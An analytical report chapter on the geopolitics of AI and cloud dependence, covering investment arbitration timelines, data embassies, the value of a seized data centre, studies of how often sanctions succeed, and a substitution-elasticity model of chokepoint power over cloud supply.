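Huawei's wait is fairly normal. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists claims by Swedish investors against other countries. Four that began in 2005 or later reached a final award on the merits. They took five to eight years, with an average of about six. The sample is small, and these figures leave out the time states then spent trying to have the awards annulled. Mealey's *Dutch Investors Win $71M In Aluminum Action Against Ukraine* (2026) reports an award published in June 2026 for shares Ukraine had renationalised in 2015.

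The crises were much shorter than a six-year arbitration. The Dutch order against Nexperia lasted seven weeks, and the American order against Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. Arbitrators can ask a state to hold off while they decide, but appointing them normally takes months. Wingtech gave notice of a treaty dispute in late 2025, but this did not restore its control over Nexperia during the shortage.

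Investors who win usually get less than they asked for, partly because they tend to claim too much. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion from Germany over the closure of nuclear plants and settled for €1.4 billion after nine years. Collecting the money can take even longer. Devas's shareholders were still fighting India in American courts in 2025, fourteen years after the cancellation.

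A treaty therefore does little to stop a government that urgently wants to take over a foreign investment. Its main effect is that a later government may have to pay compensation. That prospect, and the risk of deterring other investors, can still influence ministers before a crisis, when they can calmly decide whether a takeover is worth it.

### Data embassies

Data embassies, which the Gulf states promote as digital embassies, give a foreign government's data legal immunity similar to a diplomatic mission's. Estonia made the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps backups of essential records there, such as land and population registers, so that the state could keep working if an attack or invasion disabled its own data centres. Luxembourg supplies the building and electricity, but its officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and its courts may not order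 a search or seizure.

Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow three arrangements for hosting data. In the first, a foreign government would have its own data centre under its own law. In the second, it would use an operator's data centre under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, an ordinary cloud company in the kingdom could hold customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country. The third is the most ambitious because it could cover banks and AI companies as well as governments.

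Immunity would help against some of the tools in this section. A Saudi court could not freeze the data in a commercial dispute, and a ministry could not lawfully demand a copy. If the host broke the agreement anyway, the guest would have no quick way to enforce it. But the host would lose its other customers, who would no longer trust it with sensitive data. That is a real deterrent for Saudi Arabia, which wants to build a large hosting business.

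Data embassies offer much less protection against the other ways of losing a service. They can't prevent a drone strike or a power failure, and Saudi immunity would not keep an account open if the US government ordered an American cloud company to close it. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is less vulnerable because Estonia controls the machines and the data on them. It is also a backup, so Luxembourg could disrupt Estonian public services by closing it only if Estonia's own data centres had already failed.

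### What a seized data centre is worth

In the earlier example, an American company operates a $2 billion data centre in a mid-sized country. That country's government could appoint a trustee overnight and send in the police. It would then have the building, the power supply, the cooling and the chips.

A government that seized a data centre would probably not get much of the data. Cloud companies normally encrypt their disks, and if the keys are abroad, the police could wipe and reuse the storage but not read it. The government might even lose access to its own records. Once the operator had locked the administrator accounts, local engineers would have to install new software on thousands of machines. The government would probably also lose access to any American AI model that the data centre offered.

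The chips would still be valuable. Suppose the data centre has 20,000 of them, which cost $1.2 billion with their servers, or about $60,000 per chip. Eight recent Nvidia chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which needs 1.4 terabytes. The data centre could therefore hold about 2,500 copies of the model. If each copy answered only twenty people at a time, 50,000 officials could use the model at once, more than enough for most governments.

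The chips would age during a restart. If they stay useful for five years, a six-month restart would waste about $120 million of their value. It could easily take longer than the two to three months that one analyst estimated for Russia, which has many more engineers than most countries. Broken chips would be hard to replace without American licences.

Nexperia's Chinese business had the packaging plant but lost its supply of wafers from Europe. It rebuilt its supply chain in about a year, which it could do because China has a large chip industry of its own. A host country with capable engineers and a friendly second supplier might manage something similar with a data centre, but without them it could be left with a data centre it can't run.

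Seizure is a poor way to start a dispute because a government that takes a working data centre to win a concession loses the service on the first day. The operator's home government can also retaliate before the host restores that service. Threatening seizure works better because the operator still has something to lose. Temporary management at least lets the host offer to return control of the data centre.

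If the operator has already cut off the host government, the government has much less to lose by taking the machines, and it would have a stronger case under a treaty's security exception. How quickly it benefited would depend on preparations it could make years earlier, such as keeping readable backups elsewhere, downloading open-weight models and training people to run them.

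## How often economic coercion succeeds

The disputes over Anthropic, Nexperia and Ukraine's satellite imagery are too few to show how often economic pressure works. They are also unrepresentative, because most became public only after someone had lost access to a product or service. Researchers have built much larger samples of sanctions and threats, but these end between 1990 and 2005, so they cover trade bans, aid cuts and frozen assets but no AI services. Still, a government that loses a cloud service faces much the same choice as one that loses an export market, so these samples are a reasonable place to start.

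### One record, two success rates

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 episodes that began between the First World War and 2000. Some had several targets, goals or phases, so it scores 204 outcomes. It rates 70 of these, or 34%, as at least partly successful.

The study gave each outcome two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success. A score of 9 (3 × 3) means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the government partly achieved. If the government got everything it wanted but sanctions played only a minor part, the score is 8 (4 × 2), which counts as a failure.

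Whether Ukraine's decision in Jeddah counts as a success for coercion can depend on which measures are scored. Washington got most of what it asked for, so a scorer might give the outcome a 3. The scorer might also give the pauses in military aid, intelligence and imagery a combined 3 for their contribution, which would make the case a success. If only the imagery pause were scored, its contribution would be a 1 or a 2, and the case would count as a failure.

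The success rate varied a good deal with the size of the demand.

| What the government wanted | Outcomes scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democratic reform | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker foreign military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 33 | 30% |

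Successful sanctions also cost the target more, on average 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failed ones, excluding the extreme case of Iraq in the 1990s. Few cutoffs of AI services would do that much damage today. But even a small loss can be enough to make the target comply if complying would cost it less, as in the earlier example of a country that could avoid a $500 million loss by dropping a $50 million tax.

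Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition of the study. Pape concluded that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of them. In 8 more there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 did not involve economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes among the 115 cases in that edition, or about 4%.

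The two counts are so far apart mainly because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, often alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether they could succeed without force. The later edition gives Pape some support. It found only nine successes where relations had been hostile beforehand, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it.

Pape also used a narrower definition of sanctions. He counted a US economic threat against China over human rights as a sanction, but treated one over copyright as part of a trade war and excluded it. He also excluded attempts to weaken an enemy's economy for military reasons, which he called economic warfare. By these rules, Trump's threat to withhold chips from countries with digital taxes would be part of a trade war, and much of the EU's effort to keep software from Russian factories would be economic warfare. Pape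 accepted that pressure can work in purely economic disputes. The 4% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that closing cloud accounts would end a war, but it is little help in predicting whether a small country would repeal a tax to keep its accounts open.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Both samples consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, which could make coercion look weaker than it is. Suppose governments privately make 100 threats. In 50 cases the target gives way at once, and in 10 the government drops the threat. Governments carry out the other 40 threats, and 10 of those targets then concede. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find 10 successes in 40, or 25%, although 60 of the 100 threats worked.

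A cutoff hurts both sides, so a target that would eventually give way does better to do so before it loses anything. The targets that end up under sanctions are therefore likely to be mostly those that are determined to hold out or that thought the threat was a bluff.

Researchers can test this only where they can see the threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, used 195 disputes in which American law required officials to follow a formal procedure before imposing sanctions, so even threats that never led to sanctions left a record.

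| Subject of the dispute | Disputes | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The difference for trade barriers narrowly missed statistical significance, and only seven of the labour disputes led to sanctions. But the difference is in the same direction in all three groups. Drezner adds that some governments in the environmental disputes gave way within days of the sanctions, once they realised that Washington had meant its threats.

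These were disputes over matters such as fishing rules and import barriers, so the high success rates may not carry over to demands about security. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers both kinds of dispute. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, sanctions were threatened but never imposed. The success rate depends on how success is defined and which cases are counted. It is 27% if the target has to give in at least partly, and 41% if a negotiated settlement also counts. Excluding the 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcome the researchers could not establish raises the 41% to 56%.

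On the broader definition, 45% of the successes came before any sanctions began. This implies a success rate of roughly 46% for cases that ended as threats and 37% for those that went further, a much smaller gap than Drezner found. The researchers found their cases by searching newspapers and news archives, so they will have missed threats that stayed private. The reported threat to Ukraine's Starlink service, for example, became public only because three people talked to Reuters.

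Frequent visible failures do not prove, though, that there are many hidden successes. Drezner points out that the bias can also run the other way, since governments may keep quiet about sanctions they considered and rejected as hopeless. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) found that threats do often work, but it found no support for the bargaining theory behind the argument. If each side were studying the other, threats should succeed more often when carrying them out would cost the sender little and when the sender cares a great deal about the issue, but neither pattern appeared in the paper's data.

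They suggest that researchers should pay more attention to how officials enforce the law and how companies adjust to it. This fits several AI and cloud cases rather well. For example, Nayara seems to have lost email because Microsoft was cautious, not because the EU planned it.

### Why allies may give way more easily

A government may find its allies easier to coerce than its adversaries, although the most publicised sanctions usually involve adversaries. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) explains this by how much conflict each side expects in future. A government that concedes to an adversary loses whatever it has given up and enters the next dispute with a weaker position and a reputation for yielding. If it expects few disputes with an ally, it can simply weigh the harm from conceding against the harm from losing the supply.

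Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its national income, but it stayed in Kuwait until an American-led army drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, and Drezner attributes his loss in the June 1992 election to the dispute. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms. As with the UAE's chips, Washington was withholding something the other government wanted but did not yet have.

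In Drezner's theory, governments are also choosier about when to threaten their allies, and do so only when the ally would lose much more than they would. This would raise the success rate against allies even if allies were no more willing to compromise than anyone else.

The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work better against friendly countries. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when relations between sender and target had been cordial, 33% when they had been neutral and 19% when they had been hostile. But *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among studies that controlled for other factors, some found that allies conceded more often, some found no difference, and two found that American sanctions worked less well against allies.

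Bapat and colleagues ran a regression for every combination of eighteen factors that might explain success, 262,143 in all. Two factors made success more likely at every stage, whichever others the regression included: a severe cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution.

Researchers may disagree about allies partly because they identify them differently. Bapat and colleagues looked for a formal alliance, whereas Drezner's argument is about what governments expect to happen next. Canada and Denmark are formal allies of the United States, but a Danish minister who expects a new American demand every year has almost as much reason to hold out as an adversary would. If Washington repeatedly used access to AI against its allies, it could lose the advantage that Drezner describes.

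### When one group controls nearly the whole supply

None of these samples shows how much a target would lose if it refused. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quantifies chokepoints with a model of this loss. The model compares what a company earns if it accepts a foreign power's demands and keeps its supplies with what it earns if it refuses and loses them. The difference is the most that the foreign power can extract, because the company would refuse any larger demand.

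The simplest part of the model concerns one input, such as cloud computing, that several suppliers sell. Let $p_k$ be the price that supplier $k$ charges and $a_k$ a measure of how useful buyers find its product. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another. (In the German gas calculation, the elasticity was between gas and everything else.) The cost of one unit of useful service, when buyers choose the best mix of suppliers, is the price index

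$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{\,1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

Each supplier's term in that sum, divided by the whole sum, equals its share of buyers' spending. If a group of suppliers with a combined share $w$ leaves the market, the sum shrinks to $1-w$ times its old value. The new index is therefore

$$\frac{P'}{P} = (1-w)^{-\frac{1}{s-1}}$$

This holds only if $s$ is greater than 1. The table shows how many times more expensive the service becomes. Clayton and colleagues set $s$ to 6 for goods from different foreign countries and to 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. The value of 3 is an intermediate one for comparison.

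| Share of supply lost | s = 6 | s = 3 | s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | about 370 |

In this calculation, the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices, but buyers pay more because the remaining products suit them less well. Suppose AI services account for 1% of a country's production costs, and that this share stays the same as they become more expensive. A multiplier of 3.2 would then raise total costs by about 1.2%, and a multiplier of 19 would raise them by about 3%. If production costs were $100 billion a year, a government facing the smaller increase should refuse any demand that would cost it more than $1.2 billion a year.

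Power rises steeply as control of a market nears 100%, so even a small alternative supplier can greatly reduce it. Clayton and colleagues calculate that the United States and its allies control more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries buy. If the American group held 90% of a market and China took 10% of the market from it, the multiplier for finance would fall from 19 to about 8. China would gain less power than the group lost, because a country could manage without a supplier that had only a tenth of the market. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* is consistent with this, since it found that sanctions by several countries together succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country.

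A supplier's market share can understate what it controls, because other suppliers may also stop serving the target. The Dutch company ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court for fear of American penalties, so in a dispute with Washington its market share should have been counted with that of the American suppliers. In separate work, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain why a powerful state may prefer to pressure companies instead of governments. A company weighs only its own costs, which may be far less than its compliance is worth to the state. By giving up a few contracts, ProcoliX deprived the court of a supplier it had counted on as an alternative.

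In the model, the dominant country also has a reason for restraint. Countries that expect coercion will pay for inferior suppliers of their own. When every country does this, they all lose some of the benefits of a shared system, and the dominant country loses customers and power. It can do better by binding itself not to use its position fully, provided that others believe it. On this reasoning, the guarantee of access that the EU asked for, and did not get, could have served American interests as well as European ones. But the model assumes that such a promise would hold, which European governments doubt.

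### Putting AI and cloud services into the model

According to the European Commission, three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers held only 15% in 2022. By a rough calculation with $s$ at 3, the departure of those three companies would multiply the cost of cloud services by at least 1.8, and the departure of all non-EU providers would multiply it by about 2.6.

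These estimates are probably too low for a real crisis. The formula assumes that the remaining providers can serve everyone at the old price. Companies with 15% of the market would need almost seven times their current capacity to replace the rest, and they would have to buy the chips at the same time as everybody else. Market shares are also averages for a whole continent, and a single ministry's dependence may be very different. If a hospital runs everything on one American cloud, the American share is 100%, for which the formula gives no finite answer.

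The count of data centre projects outside the United States is even harder to use. Among projects with a known operator, American companies operate 75% by value, which would give a multiplier of 2. But besides the weaknesses already described, the 75% figure leaves out the many foreign users served by data centres in the United States.

The choice of $s$ matters as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues study the medium run, when buyers have had time to rearrange their supplies, and they say their estimates don't cover the first shock. In the first days after a cutoff, $s$ would be much lower. The customer's data may still be with the old provider, its staff have no accounts with a new one, and nobody has tested whether the replacement works. Within weeks, engineers can restore backups and move the simpler systems. Over a year or two, the customer can rewrite its software, and other providers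 can build more data centres.

When 70% of supply is lost, the multiplier is about 11 if $s$ is 1.5, but falls to 1.8 when $s$ reaches 3 and 1.3 when it reaches 6. A threat to cut off cloud services is therefore strongest at the beginning, and a target that can get through the first few weeks on backups and older software is in a much better position to refuse.

Choosing a realistic $s$ for AI services is difficult. Economists often estimate it from how buyers respond when a tariff or price changes, and Clayton and colleagues call the existing estimates for finance noisy even though banks have traded across borders for centuries. AI models improve so quickly that it is hard to tell whether a customer switched because of the price or because the new model was better. The customers who switch most often, such as developers who use OpenRouter, have designed their products to make switching easy,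 so their behaviour would give a value of $s$ far too high for a bank. Past switching is also a poor guide to the effects of a national cutoff, because those customers moved one at a time to providers with spare capacity.

The value of $s$ probably depends mostly on the task. Fable's users could choose another model the same day, while large Russian banks wanted five years to switch. Using one figure for all "AI services" would hide such differences.

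Asking companies how long they would need to switch AI providers is easy, but their answers may be unreliable. A manager who has never tried to leave a provider may forget many of the systems that depend on it, while others may be too pessimistic, as BASF was about losing Russian gas. A rehearsal gives better evidence. If a ministry shut off its main AI provider for a weekend and tried to pay benefits without it, it would learn which systems stopped and how long its staff took to restart them. The result would still be somewhat optimistic, because in a real cutoff the rest of the country would be trying to sign up with the backup provider at the same time.
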